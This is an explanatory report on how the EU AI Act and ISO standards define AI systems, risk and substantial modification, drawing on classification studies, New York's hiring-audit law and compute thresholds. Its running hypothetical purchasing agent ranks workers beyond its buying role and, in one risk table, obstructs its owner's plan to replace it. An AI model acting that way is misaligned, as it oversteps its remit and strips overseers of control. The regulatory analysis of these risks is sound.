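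A second survey asked 86 researchers to choose among sample definitions. About 65% preferred one that describes AI as solving problems or achieving goals well, rather than as imitating people. The team then read 40 policy documents from governments, companies and other organisations. Of the definitions they found, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

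The surveyed researchers were volunteers, mostly from mailing lists, although similar surveys with other recruits gave similar results. The team did not survey policymakers and relied on documents to show how they used the word. The study gives a fair picture of how the two groups used it in 2019, but no participant had to apply a legal text to a product. Krafft and colleagues recommended the OECD's 2019 definition as a model for policy, partly because the phrase "human-defined", which the OECD later removed, made clear that an AI system's goals are human goals.

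### Classification under the AI Act

The best-known attempt to apply the Act's categories to real products predates the final law and relied on drafts by the Commission, Parliament and the Council. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in companies, assessed 106 publicly described systems from ten business functions, such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. It checked whether each was an AI system and whether the Act covered it, banned it or classed it as high-risk.

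It classed 19 systems (18%) as high-risk, 44 (42%) as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. It could not establish whether the other 42 (40%) were high-risk, so the share of high-risk systems in the sample could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The Commission had estimated 5% to 15% for AI applications in general.

The definition of an AI system apparently excluded none of the 106 systems in the study, since all of them ended up in a risk class or in the unclear group. The 40% figure therefore does not show that nobody knows what AI is, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. The team's doubts were about later questions, such as which parts of a power grid count as critical infrastructure, when a recommendation to an employee becomes the allocation of a task, and whether maintenance software is part of the machine it monitors.

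The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, which publishes the data, lists further limits. Most of the systems come from industry, the sample leans towards Germany and the EU, and thin descriptions caused some of the unclear results. The team also could not account for the final Act's exception for systems that fall under a listed use but pose little risk. The 40% therefore reflects both unclear law and missing facts, and the study does not show how much each contributed.

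A larger study from 2026, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, covered 2,451 uses of AI collected from the websites of 628 German start-ups. A language model helped classify each use under the final Act, and people with legal training reviewed the results. The team could not classify 69 start-ups (11%). Of the remaining 559, it found 142 (25.4%) to be high-risk, 147 (26.3%) to have transparency duties and 270 (48.3%) to be low-risk.

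The two studies used different samples and methods and counted different things, so the fall in unclear cases from 40% to 11% does not prove that the final law is clearer. The second study classified each start-up by its riskiest product, so a company with one recruitment tool and nine harmless products would count as high-risk.

This also weakens the institute's main conclusion, that the high-risk share far exceeds the Commission's estimate. The Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute measured a share of companies. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had only one high-risk product, those products would make up about 6% of the 2,451 uses, well within the Commission's range. The real figure is probably higher, but it cannot be calculated from the published totals. The team also did not apply the exception for listed uses that pose little risk, which would have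 lowered the count.

Both samples contained only products already labelled as AI, so they offer some evidence about risk classes but hardly any about software near the edge of the definition.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, come closer to that edge. They built an online questionnaire that leads users through the Act and tested it on 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven applied it to their own projects while the researchers watched, and 67 used it alone. The researchers simplified the definition for the questionnaire and asked, among other things, whether the system infers its responses "rather than following only fixed rules".

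Many in the observed group still struggled to decide whether their project was an AI system. Some also judged a system by its possible misuse instead of its intended use, and so misclassified it. Of the ten who answered a follow-up survey, half felt confident using the tool without help. Among the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those named the question of whether other EU product laws require an outside body to assess the product.

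The study shows where practitioners hesitate but not how often they reach the wrong answer, because the researchers focused on users' difficulties and confidence and did not report an error rate. They also studied only one large company and collected the data before the Commission's guidelines appeared. Schnitzer and colleagues think the guidelines would have helped with machine learning, which the guidelines clearly include. But the researchers point out that the phrase "limited capacity", on which the exclusions depend, is undefined.

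### New York's missing audits

New York City has longer experience with a law whose scope depends on a contested definition. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to have it audited every year for racial and gender bias, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law covers a broad range of techniques, including statistical modelling and data analytics, but the tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

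Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. An employer that sorts applicants by the tool's score alone needs an audit, but one that treats the score as one of five equal criteria does not. Applicants cannot see how an employer uses the score.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested the law from an applicant's position. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell University graduates. The researchers checked the students' findings and then wrote to the employers in case they had missed anything. They counted 18 employers with published audits and 13 with notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published audits.

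It is tempting to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law, but the design cannot support that. The authors list seven possible reasons for a missing audit:

- The employer uses no such tool.
- It does not know about the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the definition.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but keeps it private to avoid lawsuits.
- It tells applicants by email or post instead of on its website.
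- It has put the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are legal and others are not, and a researcher without access to the company cannot tell which. The paper calls this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but nobody outside the companies knows how many are required to.

The replies to their letters suggest that the definition matters a good deal. Of the 26 employers that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another had published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Most employers did not answer, so these replies may not be typical, and the researchers could not check them.

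A later search had the same problem. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits and by November 2024 had found 116, in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Companies without a published audit may still be complying with the law, because tracking software does not always score people and the law does not cover employers that give the score little weight.

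Officials have more power than researchers but did not do much better. A state audit published in December 2025 examined how the city had enforced the law over two years. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department's checks were therefore weak even for employers that had accepted that the law covered them. It also had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the state comptroller's summary, as reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city similarly relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement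 in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

The AI Act could produce null compliance at its first step. A provider decides for itself whether its product is an AI system, and it does not have to tell anyone if it decides that the product is not. Local Law 144 gave New York's department no power to investigate on its own initiative. National authorities in the EU can demand documents, but they must first notice the product. In the EU, unlike in New York, a company counts as a user of AI regardless of how much weight it gives a score, so it cannot avoid that status by saying it gave the score little weight.

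### A narrower definition for road vehicles

Safety engineers have made the opposite complaint, that the definitions cover too much. Engineers from a German university and companies including Mercedes-Benz and Infineon call Article 3(1) "extremely broad and partially blurry" in *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025). They argue that any sufficiently complex rule-based program can be described as inferring predictions or making decisions. They similarly object to ISO/IEC 22989 because every program that follows human rules serves human-defined objectives.

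They prefer the definition in ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on AI safety in road vehicles. It defines an AI system as a vehicle system or component that uses at least one AI model. An AI model is a construct of logical or arithmetical operations that produces an inference or prediction from data "without being completely defined by human knowledge". The definition covers a camera system that learned from a million pictures what a pedestrian looks like, but not a braking program whose engineers chose every threshold.

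The complaint is stronger against the ISO vocabulary than against the AI Act. Nolte and colleagues quote Article 3(1) without recital 12, which excludes systems based on rules defined only by people. Still, the wording of ISO/PAS 8800, if applied outside vehicles, handles some of the Commission's examples more consistently.

| System | Commission's guidelines | Wording of ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|
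| Satellite traffic forecast learned from data | Out | In |
| Energy demand forecast learned from data | In | In |
| Chess program with a hand-written scoring formula | Out | Probably out |
| Expert system for medical diagnosis | In, with unexplained exceptions | In, as Nolte and colleagues read it |
| Sales forecast that only averages past sales | Out | Probably out |

The two learned forecasts are now classified the same way. Expert systems remain difficult to classify. Nolte and colleagues count those that draw logical conclusions from a knowledge base as AI, but one could reply that human knowledge completely defines such a system.

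The narrow definition also suits cars because carmakers must show that the whole vehicle is safe, and older standards cover the software that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out. Nolte and colleagues argue that much of the danger in automated driving comes from the unpredictable world outside the car, whether or not the software uses AI. A hand-written program can also fail to allow for a child behind a parked van. Excluding that program from an AI standard does little harm if another safety process covers it. Under the AI Act, the same narrow wording could leave more harm unexamined, because an excluded program may fall under no comparable process.

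### The purchasing agent passes easily

The purchasing agent is far from these borderline cases. Its language model learned by predicting the next token in a text, which the European Commission gives as an example of machine learning. The agent's orders are decisions because they take effect without human intervention, and they influence a physical environment by filling shelves. The agent would also meet the wording of ISO/PAS 8800, since engineers did not write down all the knowledge in its model.

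An older program for the same job might not count as AI. Software that ordered 500 boxes whenever stock fell below 100 would be excluded because a person set that rule. Software that forecast each day's sales from the past average would also be excluded, because the guidelines list this kind of store forecast among simple predictions. With the wrong numbers, either program could waste as much money as the agent. But neither could have started ranking workers, so in this case the definition does separate the systems by one kind of risk.

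The freight program that the agent wrote for itself is harder to classify. If it only compares prices by fixed rules, it looks like basic data processing. But recital 12 excludes systems based on rules that "natural persons" alone defined, and the agent wrote these rules. A literal reader could conclude that ordinary software loses the exclusion when an AI system writes it. The program is probably still not AI by itself, because it does not learn, reason or model anything. The question has little practical effect while the program works as part of the agent.

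Being classed as an AI system has few regulatory consequences for the agent's provider as long as the agent only buys goods. appliedAI classed as low-risk a system at the German retailer Otto that ordered about 200,000 items a month without human intervention. According to the appliedAI Institute, shift planning may also be low-risk if it relies on something like expected customer numbers, but it can easily become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. The agent ranks individual workers, so it has probably moved towards the high-risk class, although its status as an AI system has not changed.

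## 2024 to 2026: Systems that change after release

EU product safety law relies mostly on a single examination before a product is sold, and the AI Act takes the same approach to high-risk systems. This works well for a kettle, which changes little after it is sold. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act tacitly rests on similar assumptions about AI, namely that a company can draw a boundary around a system at release and that the system's risks then stay fairly stable. Both assumptions are less reliable for agents that adapt as they work.

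The Act has different rules for changes depending on who makes them and whether they affect the model or the system around it.

| Change | Example | Rule for a high-risk system | Rule for a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider updates its product | A vendor retrains its recruitment tool | Substantial modification, unless the provider planned for the change | Still the same model, with the same duties |
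| A customer fine-tunes the product | A company trains a model on its own orders | Substantial modification, which makes the customer the provider | The customer becomes a provider above a third of the original training compute |
| The system learns in use | Parameters adjust to users' feedback | "Continues to learn": changes that the provider predetermined do not count | Depends on who controls the weights |
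| The system rewrites itself | An agent edits its instructions, memory, tools or weights | No separate term; may count as learning or as a substantial modification | Only changes to the weights use training compute |

### When a change is substantial

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification under Article 3(23) if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The modified system then counts as a new AI system and needs a new assessment. A customer that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

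Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department starts using the software to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. The purpose, data and functions have all changed, so this is probably a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to judge:

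- The retailer uses the software for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the software on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts the results between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which makes the predictions noticeably more or less accurate.

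How freely the retailer can modify the software depends on what it means for compliance to be "affected". *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) takes this to mean, broadly, a failure to comply. On that reading, the retailer can retrain freely as long as the software still meets every requirement. Recital 128 points to a wider reading, because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. Read literally, it could even cover improvements.

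The Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product rules, sets out a middle position. As Schnurr explains, the test is whether the change creates a different hazard or a higher level of risk. Reassessment also takes less work, since the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. This approach seems the most workable for AI too, but in June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on the subject.

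The question also matters for products that predate the high-risk rules, because the rules apply to them only after a significant modification (European Commission, 2025). An old system that rewrites itself could therefore become subject to them. Its provider could hardly argue that the change was planned in the initial conformity assessment, because the system never had one.

### Is every rewrite "planned"?

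Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This description is broader than ISO's entry for continuous learning, which covers only training, so it may also cover notes an agent writes to itself.

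The exception seems to create a loophole. A provider could write in its documentation that the system may rewrite its instructions, memory and tools at any time. Every later rewrite would then be planned in some sense, and the systems that change most would need the fewest new assessments. Providers have a reason to try this because, as Schnurr points out, the breadth of the first assessment determines how much reassessment is needed later.

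Point 2(f) of Annex IV of the Act makes the loophole much smaller by requiring a detailed description of the predetermined changes to the system and its performance, together with the technical solutions that keep it compliant. A sentence that permits any change does not meet this requirement, because it describes no particular change or means of controlling it. A company that foresees its agent writing new tools has not necessarily determined what those tools may do.

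Article 3(23) requires that a change be "foreseen or planned" in the conformity assessment, which is meant to show that the system meets the requirements. Even if this condition is looser than "predetermined", as a provider might argue, it would be odd if the provider could foresee a thousand versions of its system in that assessment and show compliance for only one.

It is less clear whether anyone can write an adequate plan for a system that changes its own weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that a provider could calculate limits on how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. They know of no technique for doing this and doubt one will appear soon, because there is generally no guarantee about how a deep learning model will adapt to new data.

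Changes to tools may be easier to limit, because ordinary software can restrict what another program reads, runs or sends. A plan could allow an agent to write tools that use only price data, require each tool to pass fixed tests in an isolated environment, and keep the previous version so that staff can restore it. How the agent will use its tools is harder to predict. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. After improvements, it did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The system did not rewrite itself, but its results in one workplace still poorly predicted its results in another.

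Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. If they are right, a provider that cannot say what its system will become is not allowed to sell it for high-risk uses, which would make the law stricter than the loophole suggests. Enforcement would still depend on someone reading the provider's plan for how the system will change.

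### Change control plans for medical devices

The United States has more experience with planned changes because its medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices two years later.

In the plan, the manufacturer describes each change it intends to make and provides a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing its performance and releasing the update. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The manufacturer can then make these changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol.

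A plan may include changes that the software makes automatically and changes that differ from one hospital to the next. But the FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify and validate, and the device must keep its intended use.

Annex IV of the AI Act requires much the same content as an American plan, but the FDA examines the American plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. Under the AI Act, providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment and worker management. An overly broad plan might therefore go unread by outsiders until an official investigates an accident. Medical devices with high-risk AI are an exception, because EU law usually requires an outside body to assess them.

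Even a good plan covers only one product. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before an operation. A second system uses the estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set the threshold for raising an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the other two systems were tested with the old estimates, so the alarm system may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The risk to patients has changed without a substantial modification to any single product.

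### Feedback loops and monitoring

A provider that declares a change in advance still has duties under Article 15(4). If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which the system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The provider must also address any loops that remain.

The purchasing agent could create such a loop. Suppose it rates a warehouse worker as slow and assigns that worker to understaffed shifts. Unloading takes longer on those shifts, and the agent records the delay as further evidence that the worker is slow. The agent's parameters have not changed, so a provider that understood "learn" in ISO's narrow sense might conclude that Article 15(4) did not apply, but the description of learning in recital 128 supports applying it.

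Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies. Where relevant, they must also examine how it interacts with other AI systems, which gives the hospital's suppliers some reason to look beyond their own products. Article 12 requires the system's logs to help identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification, so a provider with a plan also has to notice when the system departs from it.

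A conformity assessment is supposed to happen before a system changes, but monitoring finds a change only afterwards. If a high-risk agent rewrites itself overnight, it could legally become a new system that no one has assessed. A provider could hold back each rewrite that falls outside the plan until someone approves it, but this would make the agent somewhat less useful.

It is also unclear who has made the change. Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that substantially modifies a system, and software is none of these. But Article 3(23) requires only "a change to an AI system", whoever or whatever causes it. The most natural reading is that the original provider stays responsible unless something the customer did caused the change.

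### The one-third rule for models

General-purpose models need a different test because they have neither an intended purpose nor an initial conformity assessment. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission considers a customer that modifies a model to be the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change it uses training compute:

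compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

For the model with 400 billion parameters described earlier, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the line is at 1.2 × 10^25. Suppose the warehouse company has its own copy of this model and fine-tunes it every night with 10^19 FLOP. That is enough to train it on about four million tokens, roughly the length of 30 novels. To reach the line, the company would need

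1.2 × 10^25 ÷ 10^19 = 1.2 million nights,

or about 3,300 years.

A smaller model would not shorten the wait, because the number of parameters is the same before and after fine-tuning and so cancels out of the comparison. In effect, the customer has to train the model on more than a third as much data as the original provider did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means more than 5 trillion. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to avoid discouraging companies from adapting small models.

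The result changes if the model generates its own training data, because the compute used to generate private training data counts towards the total for models with systemic risk. If the model wrote a hundred practice answers for each one it kept, the nightly total would rise to about 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly all of it used to write the answers. The company would then reach the threshold in about 96 years.

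Customers who cannot find out or estimate how much compute went into the original model instead use a third of the general thresholds, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a customer who does not know the original figure has a lower threshold than one who does. The substitute thresholds would change if the Commission changed the general ones. Its priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

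A customer that crosses the threshold must document only its own modification and the data it used. But if the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the customer must notify the Commission and assess the risks. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". Its spokesperson told The Stack that businesses making small modifications should not be unduly burdened.

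A small modification can still be dangerous. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, gives the hypothetical example of an organisation that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech from an internet forum. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of this material would take about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or one fifty-thousandth of the indicator's threshold.

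The Commission could still argue that the fine-tuning had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, because compute is only an indicator. But its general FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. An organisation that relied on the FAQ would probably not expect to be a provider.

### Adding up repeated changes

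The guidelines' section on modifiers refers to the compute used for "the modification" and gives no rule for adding up several modifications. This hardly matters for nightly fine-tuning, because the total stays tiny for centuries. It matters more for a company that retrains the 400-billion-parameter model four times, using 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP each time. Each round uses a tenth of the original compute and is well below the threshold, but the four rounds together use 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

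Adding the rounds of training together seems more consistent with the rule's purpose, because otherwise a company could avoid the threshold by dividing one large training run into pieces. The guidelines also leave open whether a later round should be compared with the original model or with the latest version. If each round raised the baseline for the next, a company could change a model substantially over many rounds without ever becoming a provider.

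The Commission treats everything the original provider develops from one large training run as the same model, even after release, so the provider gains nothing from dividing its work. Orrick notes that the final guidelines, unlike the draft, explicitly limit the one-third threshold to downstream companies. The original provider must keep its documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, assess that risk continuously. If the model is still below 10^25 FLOP, the provider must track its cumulative compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the total crosses that threshold.

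These duties cover many cases of continuous learning. If a model learns from customers on its provider's own servers, the provider will often count as its modifier, because the guidelines treat control over the weights as an important factor. The provider's duties then continue, however slowly the model changes.

They help less when a customer has downloaded the weights. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a larger modification would change the systemic risk. This implies that the Commission expects the provider to take smaller modifications into account. But a provider that releases its weights openly may never learn that a customer's copy retrains itself every night.

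### The purchasing agent's tools

The purchasing agent uses no training compute when it writes a program to compare freight prices, or when it edits its notes or its own instructions. Under the one-third rule, an agent could therefore replace every tool it started with and still run on an unmodified model.

Pacchiardi and colleagues defend this boundary. They argue that when a chatbot remembers things about its user, the model has not changed, because the memory only changes the model's input, but the AI system may have changed. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) stress how much can happen at the system level. They argue that an advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while an older, smaller one becomes highly agentic once it runs in a loop and can write to a database.

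The rule on substantial modification could cover such changes, but it applies only to high-risk systems. While the agent only buys goods, it has no conformity assessment to compare its new tools against. Neither the freight program nor a much riskier one, such as a program that negotiates contracts, would require a new assessment.

The result would be different if the provider had sold the agent for purchasing and shift planning from the start and had assessed it as high-risk. Suppose its plan allowed the agent to write programs that read prices and delivery times, with automatic tests and a log. The plan would cover the freight program but not a program that scored workers by their unloading speed, because the scoring program would use personal data not included in the plan and could affect some groups of workers more than others. The scoring program would probably be a substantial modification.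 If the provider had written only that the agent "may create tools as needed", it would have had no basis for distinguishing the two programs and would probably have failed to meet Annex IV before the agent wrote either of them.

### Triggers based on behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring what a modification does to a model's behaviour. Their study is one of six that the JRC (2025), the Commission's research service, published to inform work on the Act, though it does not represent the Commission's position. They would test the original and the altered model on the four groups of abilities in the framework by Burden and colleagues, and add up the differences:

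distance = Σ |*original score* − *new score*|

This measure works well for gradual change. If a year of small updates raised each of the four scores by half a point, the distance would be 2, even though no single score had moved far. Changes in the same direction also add up exactly, so a company could not hide a large change by making it in steps. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave it to policymakers to set the threshold.

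Scores for ability would not necessarily detect the model trained on hate speech, which may be no better or worse at reasoning than before. The study acknowledges that a model's propensities, and with them its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. It also describes a more sensitive measure, which compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions and corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

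similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

An observed agreement of 0.85 and an expected agreement of 0.65 give a similarity of about 0.57, where 1 means the models always agree with full confidence. This similarity measure can reveal narrow changes only if the questions cover the right subject. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the broader measure because the law defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can perform.

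Hacker and Holweg would keep a compute threshold but combine it with "consequence scanning", a structured check of whether a modification creates a new risk or increases an existing one. This would address the hate speech case more directly. They also recommend keeping an unmodified version of the model, so that investigators can run the same test on both versions and find out which company's work caused a fault. Self-modifying agents could be tested in the same way, for example by comparing the purchasing agent with a copy from its first day to see how much its notes and tools had changed its decisions.

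For high-risk systems, Schnurr suggests lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like those that already exist for medical software. To prevent gradual drift, the Commission could also require a periodic check of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Schnurr otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the rules. The paper's series received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. These companies would benefit if routine updates stayed outside the rules, although the periodic check would add to their work.

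A yearly check would suit a product with a few updates a year, but an agent can write a new tool in minutes. The purchasing agent could rank workers for eleven months before a check was due. For agents, it would make more sense to require a check whenever they gain a new permission or start to use a new kind of data.

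## 2023 to 2026: Goals nobody specified and the meaning of "risk"

If the purchasing agent's provider reassesses it after it gains a new permission, the assessment will catch only the dangers that the provider counts as risks. The ISO standards and the AI Act define "risk" differently. This matters a good deal for emergent goals, which are objectives that a system in effect pursues although nobody specified them.

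### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are those of the organisation managing the risk, and an effect is any deviation from what it expected, good or bad. A shipping company that relies on low fuel prices faces a risk in this sense whether the price later rises or falls. SC 42's guidance on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, follows ISO 31000, and its AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, uses the same concept.

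Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to SpringLex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, an unofficial copy of the law. This definition excludes good outcomes and doesn't refer to the organisation's objectives. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process, which covers only harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The table applies both approaches to three things the purchasing agent might do, assuming the agent is a high-risk system.

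| What the agent does | ISO 31000, applied by the warehouse company | Article 9 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Overpays a supplier by €200,000 | A risk to the company's aim of low costs | Not a risk, unless the loss also endangers people |
| Ranks workers for shifts, which speeds up unloading | A good effect on costs, and a risk only if the company fears lawsuits or has fair treatment among its objectives | A risk to the workers' fundamental rights |
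| Obstructs the company's plan to replace it with another program | A risk to the company's control over its business | A risk only if harm to people could follow |

ISO's definition works well for an agent that obstructs its own replacement. The company wanted to be able to replace the agent, so the obstruction is a risk even if nobody shows that a person might get hurt. The definition works badly for the shift rankings, which look like a success to the company, because workers' interests count only if the company has made them one of its objectives. Under the AI Act, the workers' rights count whatever the company wants, but an unwanted goal with no visible victim does not count as a risk.

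### Why the EU ordered its own risk standard

The Joint Research Centre explained in 2024 why the ISO texts are not enough for the Act. It found that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects individuals from AI products. It also wanted standards for the product itself, while much of the ISO work covers the organisation around it.

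The form of the ISO guidance is another obstacle. The Joint Research Centre notes that a document containing only recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity, because it contains nothing definite to comply with. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) describes a document of this kind, with guidance that any organisation can customise to its own context.

JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, therefore declined to develop its risk management standard jointly with ISO and IEC. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) attributes this decision to the specific features of the European context. The European Commission likewise considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 not aligned with the quality management system that the Act requires.

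The ISO concept of risk has nevertheless entered European standards. ISO/IEC 23894 became a European standard in February 2024. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, the draft European version of the management standard, went out for comment in November 2025, with publication planned for January 2028. A company may soon follow two European AI standards that use "risk" in different senses. An auditor who reads "no significant risks" in its files will need to know which standard the writer was using.

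### The draft standard on AI risk management

JTC 21 is instead writing prEN 18228, which draws on medical device safety. CEN-CENELEC took its definition of "risk management file" from ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, and adapted its definition of risk management from a guide for the same sector. The May 2026 draft excludes the management of risks to organisations themselves. It covers damage to property, the environment or infrastructure when that damage can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

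Under the draft, a provider starts from the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and records which characteristics of the system affect risk. It then identifies hazards and works out how each could lead to harm. For the purchasing agent, the hazard might be that it scores people by unloading speed. If older workers unload more slowly, the agent could offer them fewer shifts, and the harm would be age discrimination. The provider estimates each risk, compares it with its own criteria for what is acceptable, adds controls, tests them and evaluates the remaining risk. After release, it keeps collecting information and reviews the analysis.

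The draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but sets no acceptable levels. Two providers could therefore find the same hazard in similar agents, and one might release its product while the other held it back. An annex gives examples of hazards and the harms they can cause, but it is informative (not binding), so a provider could ignore it and still meet the standard.

An emergent goal is at most a hazard in this scheme, since it harms nobody until the system acts on it. The provider must think of the goal, or the kind of behaviour it would produce, before any later step can deal with it.

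The Finnish standards association SFS (2026) accepted comments on CEN-CENELEC's draft from 10 May to 9 July 2026, and the German enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the standard on 30 March 2027, eight months before the high-risk rules start to apply to listed uses. The Commission must also assess the text and cite it within those eight months if providers are to have a presumption of conformity from the first day.

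The hurry could limit the effect of late comments. CEN-CENELEC decided that a positive enquiry can replace the usual formal vote for the most delayed AI standards. In that case, the committee will address comments from the enquiry in the next version. If the risk standard takes this route, a national body that asked in autumn 2026 for clearer treatment of emergent goals would have to wait for the second edition.

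### Objectives inside the system, purpose outside it

The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system, first published in February 2025, distinguish a system's internal objectives from its external intended purpose. The objectives are the goals of the tasks the system performs, while the intended purpose is the use for which the provider offers it, including the setting and conditions of use. In the guidelines' example, a company's virtual assistant may have the objectives of answering questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, and its intended purpose may be to help one department with certain tasks. Achieving that purpose also depends on suitable documents, the right data and sensible instructions for use.

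The guidelines further divide objectives by how they arise. Explicit objectives are stated goals that the developer encodes directly, for example as a cost function to minimise or a reward to maximise. Implicit objectives are unstated goals that an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. They may come from the training data or the system's interaction with its environment.

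This second category closely fits emergent goals. The legislators had already dropped the term "human-defined" from the definition of an AI system, and the guidelines now describe how a goal can arise without anyone choosing it. A provider can hardly argue that the legislators never considered such goals.

The purchasing agent's main instruction, however, fits neither category well. "Keep the warehouse stocked at low cost" is a clearly stated goal, but it was typed by a customer, not encoded by a developer. Developers of language-model agents usually supply a system that will pursue whatever its user asks for, within limits. The user then sets the explicit objective after release, and much of what the agent does depends on how it interprets an instruction its provider has never seen.

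The agent's intended purpose, buying goods, largely decides its legal class, whatever objectives it pursues. The guidelines only explain how to decide whether software is an AI system. Article 9 covers what a provider should do when the agent's objectives diverge from its intended purpose.

### Does Article 9 reach emergent goals?

The European Commission's *Article 9*, a copy of the provision as of July 2026, sets out four steps for the provider of a high-risk system:

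- (a) identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when the system's use accords with its intended purpose;
- (b) estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge during such use and during reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- (c) evaluate other risks that come to light in the data collected after release;
- (d) adopt measures against the risks identified in step (a).

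A provider that wanted to leave emergent goals out of its file would probably begin with the intended purpose, because the search in step (a) starts there and an emergent goal is not part of any intended purpose. Someone looking for the dangers of buying goods will think of wrong orders and unsafe products, but has no particular reason to think of shift workers.

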